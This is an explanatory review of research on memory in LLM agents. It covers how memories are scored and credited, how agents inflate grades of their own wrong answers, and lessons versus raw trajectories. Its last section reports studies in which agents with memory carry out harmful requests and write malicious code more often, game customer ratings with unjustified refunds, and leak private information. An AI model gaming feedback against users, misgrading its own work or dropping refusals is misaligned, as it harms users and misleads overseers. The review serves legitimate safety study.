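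Keeping only a method's best result is reasonable when the same action always has the same effect, since anything that worked once will work again. When results depend partly on luck, one lucky success gives a bad method a perfect score that later failures cannot lower. A method that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten uses. Exploration makes the problem worse by giving every bad method more chances to succeed by luck.

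MEMOIR comes close to this rule, because its scores can rise but never fall. After each answer, a memory gains credit according to how many of its words appear in the answer, up to a maximum of 1. Anand and colleagues chose this deliberately. When they let scores decay, the share of evidence the agent found for questions that combine several facts fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points, because a fact can go unused for many sessions and then become essential. Disuse doesn't make a fact about a user less true, but a method's failures are evidence that it is a bad one, so the argument for never lowering scores doesn't extend to methods.

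### Which memory deserves the credit

A task's outcome also depends on how hard the task was and on what else the agent read. MemRL gives the same reward to every memory in the context window, including any the model did not use.

Zhang and colleagues report that tasks succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time when the retrieved memories had the lowest scores and 88.1 per cent when they had the highest. Scores therefore predict success, but differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern even if the memories did not help, because memories retrieved for easy tasks collect high scores and go on being retrieved for easy tasks.

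Simsek's simulation shows how misleading these scores can be. Thirty specialist memories, each with a usefulness of 0.85, came up only on hard tasks, where the base success rate was 28 per cent. Seventy general memories of mixed quality also came up on easy tasks, where the base rate was 78 per cent. The correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was −0.33, so the ranking was worse than random. Using only the results from hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still weak. A builder who deleted the lowest-scoring memories would remove the specialists first.

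Wu and colleagues control for task difficulty by running each task with and without the retrieved memories and using the difference in outcome as the reward. Suppose one memory is retrieved on tasks that the agent already solves 90 per cent of the time and makes no difference to them, while another raises success on hard tasks from 20 to 50 per cent. Raw success rates would rank the first memory higher, even though only the second helps. Using the difference gives the first memory a score of zero and the second a score of 30 points. The drawbacks are that each task must be run twice and that the reward is noisier, because the difference between two chance outcomes varies more than either one.

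Comparing results with and without memory still does not separate the effects of memories that the software retrieved together. In another of Simsek's tests, a memory with a usefulness of 0.90 always appeared alongside one with a usefulness of 0.05. After 10,000 tasks, both had a Memory Worth of about 0.49. Their scores began to differ clearly only when the useful memory appeared alone in about 30 per cent of tasks, although the exact share depends on the set-up.

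The same thing happened with real text. A note on how to reverse a list in Python and a general note on list methods both ended with a score of 0.77, although only the first helped with the tasks. Their wording was so similar that the search usually returned both. To find memories that score well without helping, a developer can occasionally leave out one retrieved memory at random and record the result.

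Liao and colleagues address how to credit a memory that helps an agent indirectly, by leading it to write a better memory that then helps on a later task. In the Redis example, the stored lesson shaped the second trajectory. If that trajectory later helps the agent, MemRL gives the lesson no credit unless the software also retrieves the lesson.

MemQ keeps a family tree for this purpose. Whenever the model writes a new memory, the software records which memories it had read, and these become the new memory's parents. After each task, the software computes a correction for every memory $m$ that the model read:

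$$\delta=r+\gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}})-Q(m)$$

The reward $r$ is the immediate result, and $\gamma Q(m_{\text{new}})$ is the expected value of the memory the task produced. The software then passes the correction back through the tree, multiplying it by $\gamma\lambda$ at each generation. The parameter $\lambda$ now controls how quickly the correction shrinks. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a parent gets 45 per cent of the correction and a grandparent about 20 per cent.

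MemQ averaged 56.2 per cent on held-out tasks, compared with 53.2 for MemRL. On three benchmarks, Liao and colleagues also tested a version that did not pass corrections to ancestors. It scored 4.4 to 8.6 points lower on held-out tasks than the full system, which is good evidence that passing corrections to ancestors helped. Compared with the memory-free agent, MemQ's spread between runs was larger on two benchmarks, smaller on two and the same on one, so it did not generally make results less repeatable.

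MemQ partly protects against lock-in by sometimes picking memories at random from the similar ones. But it also encourages lock-in by starting each new memory with the average score of its parents, so the descendants of a lucky memory rank highly before they have any results of their own. The tree also records only what the model was shown, so ancestors can get credit for advice that the model ignored.

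### When agents grade their own work

All these methods depend on a trustworthy reward. Benchmarks provide one because they include the correct answers, but in ordinary work the agent or a similar model often has to judge the result. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in these judgments affect memory.

Let $U$ be 1 if a stored answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the agent's own grade for that answer. The score is inflated by $b=r-U$. The *Echo Gap* has two parts. Wrong memories get scores that are too high on average, and those with the most inflated scores influence later tasks the most.

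On a set of factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 per cent of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent and GPT-5.4 41 per cent, so wrong answers often enter memory marked as right. We can't use these figures to rank the models, because the method of checking answers differed between the banks.

Inflation can affect later work through two channels. In the retrieval channel, the software favours memories with high scores, so inflated ones come up more often. Asadolahi and colleagues assume that the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a smaller $T$ favours high scores more strongly. With $W$ wrong memories scored $b$ and $R$ right ones scored 1, the wrong ones' share of retrieval is

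$$\frac{We^{b/T}}{We^{b/T}+Re^{1/T}}$$

Suppose there are 10 wrong memories and 90 right ones, and $T=0.5$. With accurate scores, $b$ is 0 and the share is 10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39), or 1.5 per cent. If the agent gives its wrong answers a score of 0.8, the share rises to 49.5 / (49.5 + 665), or 6.9 per cent, so the agent sees wrong memories nearly five times as often.

Ignoring the scores would give the wrong memories a share of 10 per cent, so in this example inflated scores are still better than none. This is because the theorem assumes that every right memory scores 1 and no wrong one scores higher. If the grader also marked down right answers, selecting memories by score could do worse than selecting them at random.

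The trust channel has an effect even if the software retrieves memories by similarity alone. The wrong memories then make up the same 10 per cent of what the model reads, but each is labelled as correct, so the model is more likely to copy its answer. If the software both ranks by score and shows the score to the model, the two effects multiply.

### Why a checker needs different blind spots

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the stored answers. Asadolahi and colleagues show why this may fail. Suppose that the software moves each score a fraction $w$ of the way towards the checker's grade. The inflation that remains, $b'$, has variance

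$$\operatorname{Var}(b')=\bigl(1-w(1-\beta)\bigr)^2\operatorname{Var}(b)+w^2\operatorname{Var}(\eta)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how far the checker's errors repeat the agent's, and $\eta$ is the rest of the checker's error. With $w=0.5$ and $\eta$ ignored, a quarter of the variance remains if the checker's errors are unrelated to the agent's ($\beta=0$), and 56 per cent remains if $\beta=0.5$. If $\beta=1$, all of it remains, because the checker approves the agent's mistakes for the same reasons the agent made them.

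Asadolahi and colleagues call the requirement the Error-Independence Assumption and say it is necessary for correcting inflation. Their formula supports the weaker claim that a checker with $\beta$ of 1 or more cannot reduce this variance, but one that shares only some of the agent's errors can still reduce it a little.

One experiment compared several checkers on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Before any correction, the correlation between a memory's score and its correctness was 0.22. Correcting the scores using the right answers raised it to 0.97.

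| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the inflation | Correlation of its grades with correctness | Correlation of scores with correctness after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Search for outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

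Asking the same model repeatedly gave errors almost unrelated to the inflation, but this helped little because the grades barely correlated with whether the answers were right. GPT-5.4 was better at recognising right answers but shared more of the agent's mistakes. Adding more judges from the same family did not solve this, because averaging removes only the errors they do not share.

Looking up outside evidence was by far the most effective method. Its grades tracked the truth far better than any other checker's, and its errors were almost unrelated to the inflation. Because it beat GPT-5.4 on both, comparing the two can't show how much each quality contributed. The questions were also unusually hard for the agent, which had approved 144 of its 300 answers when only 15 of those 144 were right. A model judge would probably do better on work where the agent is usually correct.

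### A test on database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a correction method called LUCID on 1,534 questions that an agent had to answer by writing SQL queries. The agent read the four most similar past attempts, each labelled with the grade the agent had given it. The labels did not affect which attempts the software retrieved, so only the trust channel could operate.

LUCID looks for signs of error that it can detect without knowing the right answer. It flags a stored query that crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question calls for an answer, or that filters on a name missing from the question, which may be left over from another task. LUCID then changes the memory's label from right to wrong but keeps its content, so the agent can still read it as a warning.

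About 90 per cent of the flagged memories were wrong, compared with 46 per cent of all memories. LUCID missed many errors, but a checker that flags sparingly can still be useful. If marking down a good memory does as much harm as marking down a bad one does good, flagging helps as long as more than half of the flags are correct.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
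| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agent with self-graded memory still outscored the agent with no memory, even though it had approved 76 per cent of its own wrong answers. But it led by only about 25 questions, and the no-memory agent has only one score. Correcting the labels added another 2.9 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in both runs. The corrected and self-graded agents differed only in their stored labels, so the gain is good evidence that false labels hurt performance. Two runs are too few to show whether correcting the labels also makes an agent's results more repeatable, and the corrected agent's two scores were further apart than the self-graded agent's.

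The same idea suits other kinds of work. A coding agent can check whether its program compiles and passes tests, and a research agent can check whether a cited page exists and supports the claim. Such checks also miss some errors, such as a harmful shortcut that passes every test, but they are less likely to miss the same errors the model does.

The evidence that inflation builds on itself is weaker. Asadolahi and colleagues model a loop in which wrong memories cause new errors, some of which enter memory marked as right. In their test, the agent erred 32 per cent of the time when none of the memories it read was falsely marked as right, and 61 per cent of the time when all were. From such measurements, the model predicts that 45 per cent of the memories marked as right will be wrong, while a version without the loop predicts 28 per cent. The observed share was 42 per cent.

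That version assumes that an agent outside the loop would make errors 32 per cent of the time, but the agent with no memory got 47.6 per cent of the questions wrong. If the grader had approved its answers at the same rates, 76 per cent of the wrong ones and 90 per cent of the right ones, 43 per cent of the approved answers would have been wrong. An agent that never read its memory would have produced almost the same share of false labels, so the match does not show that errors compounded.

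## Keeping raw records or turning them into lessons

Filters and scores determine which memories an agent keeps and uses. A builder also has to choose between storing trajectories, which are accurate but long, and storing lessons, which are short but inferred.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue for lessons because raw trajectories are too long and cluttered to apply directly to new tasks. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) adds that a trajectory shows an agent outdated details along with the useful procedure. The case for keeping trajectories is that a model can go back to them and draw a different conclusion, whereas a lesson leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant.

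### How a deleted lesson can return

As in the Redis example, a deleted lesson can return because the trajectories it shaped are still in memory. So are any other lessons the model has already drawn from them. For each new lesson a model writes, Wang and colleagues split the risk of this error reproduction into three parts:

$$\Pr(\text{a faulty lesson arises this way and enters memory})=q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

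Here $q$ is the chance that the source material includes a trajectory that the agent produced while it could see a faulty lesson, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the chance that the faulty new lesson gets past any filter.

Suppose a developer deletes the mistaken rule about starting Redis, and that $q=0.5$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.9$. Each new lesson then has a 9 per cent chance of bringing the mistake back. If these rates stay the same, the mistake has an 85 per cent chance of returning at least once in the next 20 lessons. A filter that halves $\eta$ lowers this only to 60 per cent. Setting aside every trajectory in which the agent had read the rule reduces $q$ to zero, but the software can do this only if it logged which lessons the agent read on each task.

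Wang and colleagues looked for signs of error reproduction in their own logs. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if the agent had read a flagged lesson while producing the trajectories from which the new one was drawn. The largest difference in likelihood was 55 percentage points.

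This association does not establish causation, because differences in task difficulty could also produce it, as with outcome scores. A lesson could also be flagged after only three retrievals, and the paper does not report how many lessons were in each group. A direct test would delete the same lesson from two copies of a memory, remove the trajectories it influenced from only one copy, and compare how often the lesson returns.

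### Lessons that lost their value

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested lesson-writing under favourable conditions. In their main tests, the models drew lessons from successful trajectories or correct solutions, so bad source material could not explain bad lessons. The models wrote some memories in a single pass through all the material and streamed others, updating their lessons after each small batch.

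Lessons often helped at first and then became less useful. On simulated shopping tasks, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory succeeded 64 per cent of the time with lessons from 8 examples, but only 20 per cent with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, each requiring a program that turns one coloured grid into another. The model worked through them repeatedly, updating its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution in view. After ten rounds, it solved only 54 per cent of the 19 puzzles.

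Part of this drop probably occurred because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, some of them by luck. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the model solved 70.0 per cent with lessons from a single pass and 55.8 per cent with streamed lessons. That 14-point difference is better evidence of harm than the fall from 100 per cent.

They also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

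| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, average success had hardly changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles in ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time. The lessons had made it more consistent in both success and failure. By the tenth round, it could still solve only 20 puzzles, and it solved them less reliably, about 64 per cent of the time.

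Keeping the original material worked much better than turning it into lessons. On a larger set of these puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 per cent without memory, 76.6 per cent with the correct solutions to earlier puzzles in its context window, and 43.2 per cent with streamed lessons after 400 updates. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.6 per cent without memory, 91.1 per cent with records of past attempts, and between 57.1 and 75.3 per cent with three lesson-writing methods.

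The household records were condensed accounts of single attempts, so shortening each record was safe. Merging many attempts into general rules caused the losses. Lessons worked better than records in a few cases. On tasks involving simulated phone apps, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 per cent with one lesson-writing method and at most 70 per cent with records.

Zhang and colleagues also let four stronger models manage their own memories while working on the puzzles, free to revise and delete them. All four improved at first and later declined. The peaks are partly luck, so comparing the final scores with those without memory is fairer. After 400 updates, GPT-5.5 had fallen from 78 per cent without memory to 68, DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen from 28 to 18, GLM 5.2 was back at 22, and Claude Sonnet 5 had risen from 40 to 48. Each score covers only 50 puzzles, so a 10-point change is five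 puzzles. Memory clearly did not keep improving these agents, but the evidence that it left them worse off is mixed.

### The same records can produce different memories

Another comparison used the same trajectories and changed only the update schedule. On household tasks, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with lessons updated as trajectories streamed in than with lessons written in one pass. Performance declined faster when a batch mixed several kinds of task, while writing lessons separately for each kind helped.

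This is direct evidence of path dependence. The agents had the same experience, but their abilities differed because a model summarised that experience at different times and in different groups. Even a minor setting, such as how often an agent updates its notes, can therefore affect what it learns. In the Redis example, an agent that writes a lesson on the day of the first connection error might conclude that the tests are broken. If it waits a month and reads all the logs together, it can see that the tests pass whenever Redis is running.

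The researchers varied what the model could see and change after each puzzle to find out which part of the update lowered its accuracy. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model could do with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| See old lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See old lessons, add new ones and delete | 64.0% |
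| Add new lessons without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting old lessons was the most damaging step, but the table gives only modest support for this. Preventing the model from rewriting lessons raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs when it could rewrite them. Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by another 20 points, which suggests that early lessons were distorting later ones.

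Hiding old lessons did not help when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, and the memory filled with near-duplicates until it no longer fitted in the context window. Letting the model add and delete lessons but not rewrite them worked better than letting it only add them, whether it updated after every puzzle or after every eight, so a builder who wants to keep lessons could follow that rule.

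### What repeated rewriting removes

Suppose each rewrite has a 98 per cent chance of preserving a detail, such as the condition under which a rule applies. The detail has an even chance of surviving 34 rewrites, but less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving 200. Writing the lesson in a single pass through the original records carries this risk only once.

In one household test, GPT-5.4 wrote the first set of lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept updating them. After 20 updates, the memory held 42 notes, including a tip that the agent could cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. After 200 updates, that tip was gone, and 21 of the 38 remaining notes began with an instruction to light the target with a desk lamp. Only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed the lamp. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 tasks with the original lessons and 22 with the final ones, compared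 with 19 without memory.

A single update can also do this damage. In a similar run, one update merged 50 notes into one long procedure for every kind of task, and the same agent's successes fell from 37 to 24.

Rewriting can also make a lesson's score meaningless. ExpeL, a method that keeps a list of rules and counts votes for each, began one run with a rule about examining one object using another. Edits turned it into general advice about choosing simple actions, and then into advice to do whatever advances the current goal. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions. Any outcome score has this problem if the software carries it over when the text changes.

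*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that counts how many times a model has independently derived the same lesson, and preserves the count when lessons merge. This count measures support better than votes for edits do, but trajectories that the lesson helped shape can inflate it, as the second Redis trajectory would.

### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

Anti-Persistence, a method from Wang and colleagues, stores trajectories and their outcomes but no lessons. When a new task arrives, the agent can read similar trajectories directly, or a model can turn them into temporary guidance. The guidance may describe actions to copy, a general plan or mistakes to avoid. The software chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, but sometimes tries others to explore. It deletes the guidance when the task ends.

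The researchers tested this with three open models on household, shopping and elementary science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and took a test on held-out tasks after each round. The table gives average success after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Average held-out success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
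| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with fresh guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Lessons did better than no memory in all nine combinations, but trajectories did better than lessons in seven of them, and adding lessons to trajectories lowered the average by about 4 points. Fresh guidance did not require more model calls overall. The agent made about 9.3 calls per task, including those that wrote the guidance, compared with 9.5 for trajectories and 10.2 for lessons.

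These averages don't show how much of the gain came from discarding the guidance, because the full method also chooses how to use the records. A separate experiment stored the guidance for later tasks but let the agent use it in the same way, and success fell in all four settings.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
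| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

This is good evidence that reusing old guidance hurt these agents, especially the weaker one. It does not show that old errors were causing new ones, since guidance that suited one task could have been wrong for the next.

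Checking lessons before storing them helped only partly. On shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 vet each lesson raised the success rate of an agent with lesson memory from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The researchers report no spread for these figures, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

Anti-Persistence raised success rates, but there is no sign that it made results more repeatable across separate agents. The standard deviation across three runs averaged 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 for trajectories alone, though three runs are too few to show that the spread grew.

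*Beyond Retrieval* recommends a similar arrangement, in which detailed records stay in storage and the agent gets a short account tailored to the current task, including which values it must look up again. In the paper's experiments, raw trajectories became less useful as histories grew longer, while tailored accounts kept more of their benefit.

### Where lessons did better

Ouyang and colleagues reported clear gains from lessons when they introduced ReasoningBank. On WebArena, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 40.5 per cent of tasks without memory, 42.1 per cent when it retrieved whole trajectories and 48.8 per cent with ReasoningBank's lessons. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 41.7 per cent without memory, 42.6 with trajectories and 46.3 with lessons. Lessons also gave the best results on repairs to real software projects, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0 per cent without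 memory, 53.4 with trajectories and 57.4 with lessons.

ReasoningBank also benefited from failures. A failed trajectory is a poor example to copy, but a lesson drawn from it can state what went wrong. On WebArena's shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent, while the trajectory method's score rose only from 40.6 to 41.7 per cent.

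ReasoningBank also adds new lessons without rewriting old ones, which avoids one source of the damage described above. Its gains still depend on test conditions. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, agents using it did worse than agents with no memory.

Lessons have a clearer advantage when the new work differs from the old. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories only from benchmarks other than the one being tested. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3 per cent of tasks without memory, 53.4 per cent with trajectories and 56.0 per cent with general lessons. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The lessons that transferred were mostly about ways of working, such as inspecting an interface before editing code and testing the result afterwards. Trajectories tended to lead the agent to reuse commands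 and details that did not fit the new task.

Lessons beat trajectories by about 13 tasks out of 490 in that study, so the lead could partly be luck. The advantage was also small in PATH-Bench. Clin, which stores causal rules, had the highest average on multi-turn tool tasks under helpful histories, at 46.3 per cent, but simple retrieval of trajectories scored 45.5 per cent.

The household, shopping and puzzle tests that favoured records all repeat a few kinds of task, so an old record often closely matches the new problem. An agent that does similar work every week should probably rely on records, while one that moves between unfamiliar projects has more to gain from lessons, provided it can still consult the records they came from.

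### How one failed trial can end a search

A lesson can also stop an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents that choose training data for other models. On each attempt, an agent picks a subset of the data, trains the model on it and sees the score. Its memory stores these choices and scores as evidence, separate from claims about what they mean.

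In one run, the agent was selecting data to train a model that identifies cell types. After filtering out uncertain examples, it tried rebalancing the data so that rare types made up a larger share, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent recorded that rebalancing does not help and never tried it again. The evidence was accurate, but it covered only one form of rebalancing with one filter. The drop was also small enough to have been chance, since each score came from a single training run.

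CaliMem makes the agent predict each score before it runs the experiment. In an illustration based on this case, the agent predicts that the score will rise by 0.01, but it falls by 0.007. The mismatch prompts the agent to look for a cause, and it records that rebalancing failed when combined with that filter. It can then try rebalancing again under other conditions.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on two biological tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. Memory alone raised the scores by 0.4 and 1.7 points, so overgeneralised claims did not cancel the benefit of remembering. Adding predictions raised them by another 0.5 and 1.7 points. Predictions without memory had little effect, probably because the agent had nowhere to keep what it learned from its mistakes.

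### Signs that lessons are doing harm

A builder who keeps the original records can compare three copies of the agent on the same probe tasks: one with no memory, one with the records and one with the lessons. If the copy with the lessons does worse than the copy with the records, the summarising is losing something useful. The comparison should include success on each task, because the average can stay almost level while some tasks become impossible, as happened after the first round on the 33 puzzles.

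Rebuilding the lessons from the same records in different batches shows how much they depend on the update schedule. If two rebuilt memories lead to different behaviour on the probes, some of what the agent has "learned" comes from the schedule. Another quick check is to tell the model to treat its notes as tentative hints. If accuracy improves, the model has been relying on bad notes. In one of the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an automatic search for better prompts found this instruction, and accuracy with a damaged memory rose from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent.

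Problems can also be visible in the notes themselves. If the memory suddenly shrinks, rules that should have stayed separate have probably been merged. Signs of more gradual damage include duplicates, rules that have lost the conditions under which they apply, and many notes about a rare kind of task. If a deleted lesson returns in different words, the agent is probably still using trajectories that the lesson influenced.

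Mistakes are harder to detect in lessons about what to avoid, such as the Redis agent's note to skip the tests. The logs will contain no new failures, and the only sign will be that the agent has not tried the option since it wrote the note. Occasionally running a task without the note will show whether the option works after all.

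## What accumulated memory does to values and judgement

Most tests so far measure whether an agent completes its tasks, but an agent can complete more tasks while also becoming more willing to carry out a harmful request or agree with a user who is wrong. Some change is welcome, such as continuing to write short reports for a user who asked for them. Change becomes drift when the agent applies a preference to work it wasn't meant for, when the preference alters the agent's answer to a factual question, or when the agent starts doing things it used to refuse.

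Lam and colleagues use the term goal drift for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases built up in memory. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how models' beliefs change over many sessions, separates changes based on evidence from those caused by conversational pressure.

### Refusals after ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether a coding agent with memory still refused harmful requests. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a software-repair benchmark for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies in its context window and asked it to write malicious code. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests, and 0.6 per cent led to a successful attack. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent, and 20.6 per cent led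 to a successful attack. It did not refuse the remaining 25 per cent, but its output did not count as a successful attack.

The extra text might have weakened the agent's refusals regardless of its content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. Some agents used a fixed set of memories from Agent Workflow Memory, while others used ReasoningBank and added lessons as they worked.

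With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out) rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On average, it rose from 47.1 to 59.0 per cent on 100 harmful browser tasks, from 48.8 to 52.2 per cent on 657 other web tasks, and from 22.5 to 30.2 per cent on 269 hazardous household tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise on the browser tasks, from 17 to 23 per cent, could be due to chance, but that is a much less plausible explanation for a rise in all 21 comparisons, even though they share models and test tasks.

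Zhao and colleagues checked the effect of length by removing the memories and expanding the standing instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates on the browser tasks as percentages.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
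| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

On the household tasks, the same five models averaged 23.3 per cent without memory, 29.9 with it and 22.7 with longer instructions. This is good evidence that the content of the memories mattered. However, the text added in the control spelled out the agent's instructions in more detail, which may have made the agent more careful. Irrelevant records of the same length would have been a more neutral comparison.

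Annotators then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the retrieved memories described how to carry out actions, such as opening an object and placing something inside, but not when to stop. In others, memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. These formatting cases made up at most 17 per cent of the total on the browser tasks, but between 18 and 39 per cent on the household tasks, depending on the model. In these cases the agent had become more capable but not necessarily more willing to do harm, so the attack success rate somewhat overstates the change in its values.

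Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Most of the decline in safety came early in an agent's history and did not reverse. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent over more than 800 steps. This is a small change, and it comes from a single run.

A simple precaution is to tell the model that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. Shao and colleagues found that this raised their coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, recovering little more than a quarter of the loss. Since the content of the memories causes the loss, it would also be worth testing an agent that decides whether to accept a request before it retrieves any memories.

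### Repeating what once earned a high rating

Shao and colleagues also describe *deployment-time reward hacking*, in which an agent repeats actions that earned good feedback, even when those actions go against the interests of the user or the business. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a history of actions and feedback, then a request for which the previously rewarded action was wrong. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

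On average, the seven models acted against the user's or the business's interests in 71.8 per cent of cases with memory and in none without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so most often and GPT-5 least often. Telling the models to treat memories as references lowered the average to 51.4 per cent. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so these figures measure how readily a model follows a misleading history, not how often an agent would acquire one.

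A simulation gives some idea of how an agent might develop a harmful habit by itself. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed steady until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became much more common. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

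This result comes from a single run, and the explanation from reading its logs. Restoring the memory from round 60 without the refund record and repeating the ten requests would show whether that record was responsible. If one incident can have this effect, two copies of an agent could behave identically for months and then diverge because only one of them dealt with a particular customer.

More accurate scoring would not prevent this. When an agent inflates its own grades, outside evidence can correct them, but here the rating is accurate because the customer really was pleased. Suppose that unjustified refunds earn a good rating 95 per cent of the time and polite explanations of the rules earn one 60 per cent of the time. An agent that tries both and keeps accurate averages will correctly learn that refunds earn better ratings, and more experience will make it more certain. The builder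 has to change what the score measures, for example by counting any refund outside the company's policy as a failure, however the customer rates it.

### Tracing failures to an agent's own updates

An agent with memory may behave badly for reasons unrelated to its memory, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent that updates itself with a copy that does not. Both work as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including email, calendar entries, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the agent does five ordinary tasks, receives feedback and may update itself. The researchers then turn updating off and give both copies five tasks that they can complete safely, but in which a habit from the earlier tasks could do harm.

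Depending on the sequence, the agent can rewrite its operating rules, its tools, or its procedures for keeping, retrieving and condensing memories. In one kind of failure, an agent learns to combine details from several sources for one task and then does so for every task, even when the recipient has no right to the information.

Across three recent models, updating raised task completion on the later tests from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. The agents that updated themselves also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while their paired copies failed none. The copies failed none largely because a model had rewritten each test up to five times to find a version that the updated agent failed and its copy passed.

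The results for all the versions tried during the search are more informative. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent), and the copies without updates failed 833 (24.3 per cent). This gap of about eight points is far smaller than 44 per cent against zero, and most of the updated agents' failure rate was also present without updates. Even this comparison favours finding a gap, because the researchers started with tests that the copy without updates had already passed once, then searched for tests that separated the two.

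Agents that changed their memory procedures failed 37.1 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for those that changed their rules and 55.8 per cent for those that changed their tools. The memory failures often happened because an update had removed the context in which a piece of information applied. With memory updates, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0 per cent of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8 per cent.

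A judge model also rated whether each failure came from an earlier update, but these ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment. Das and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the paired copies can attribute a failure only to the updating process as a whole. To attribute it to a particular update, a tester would need a copy of the agent that lacks only that update.

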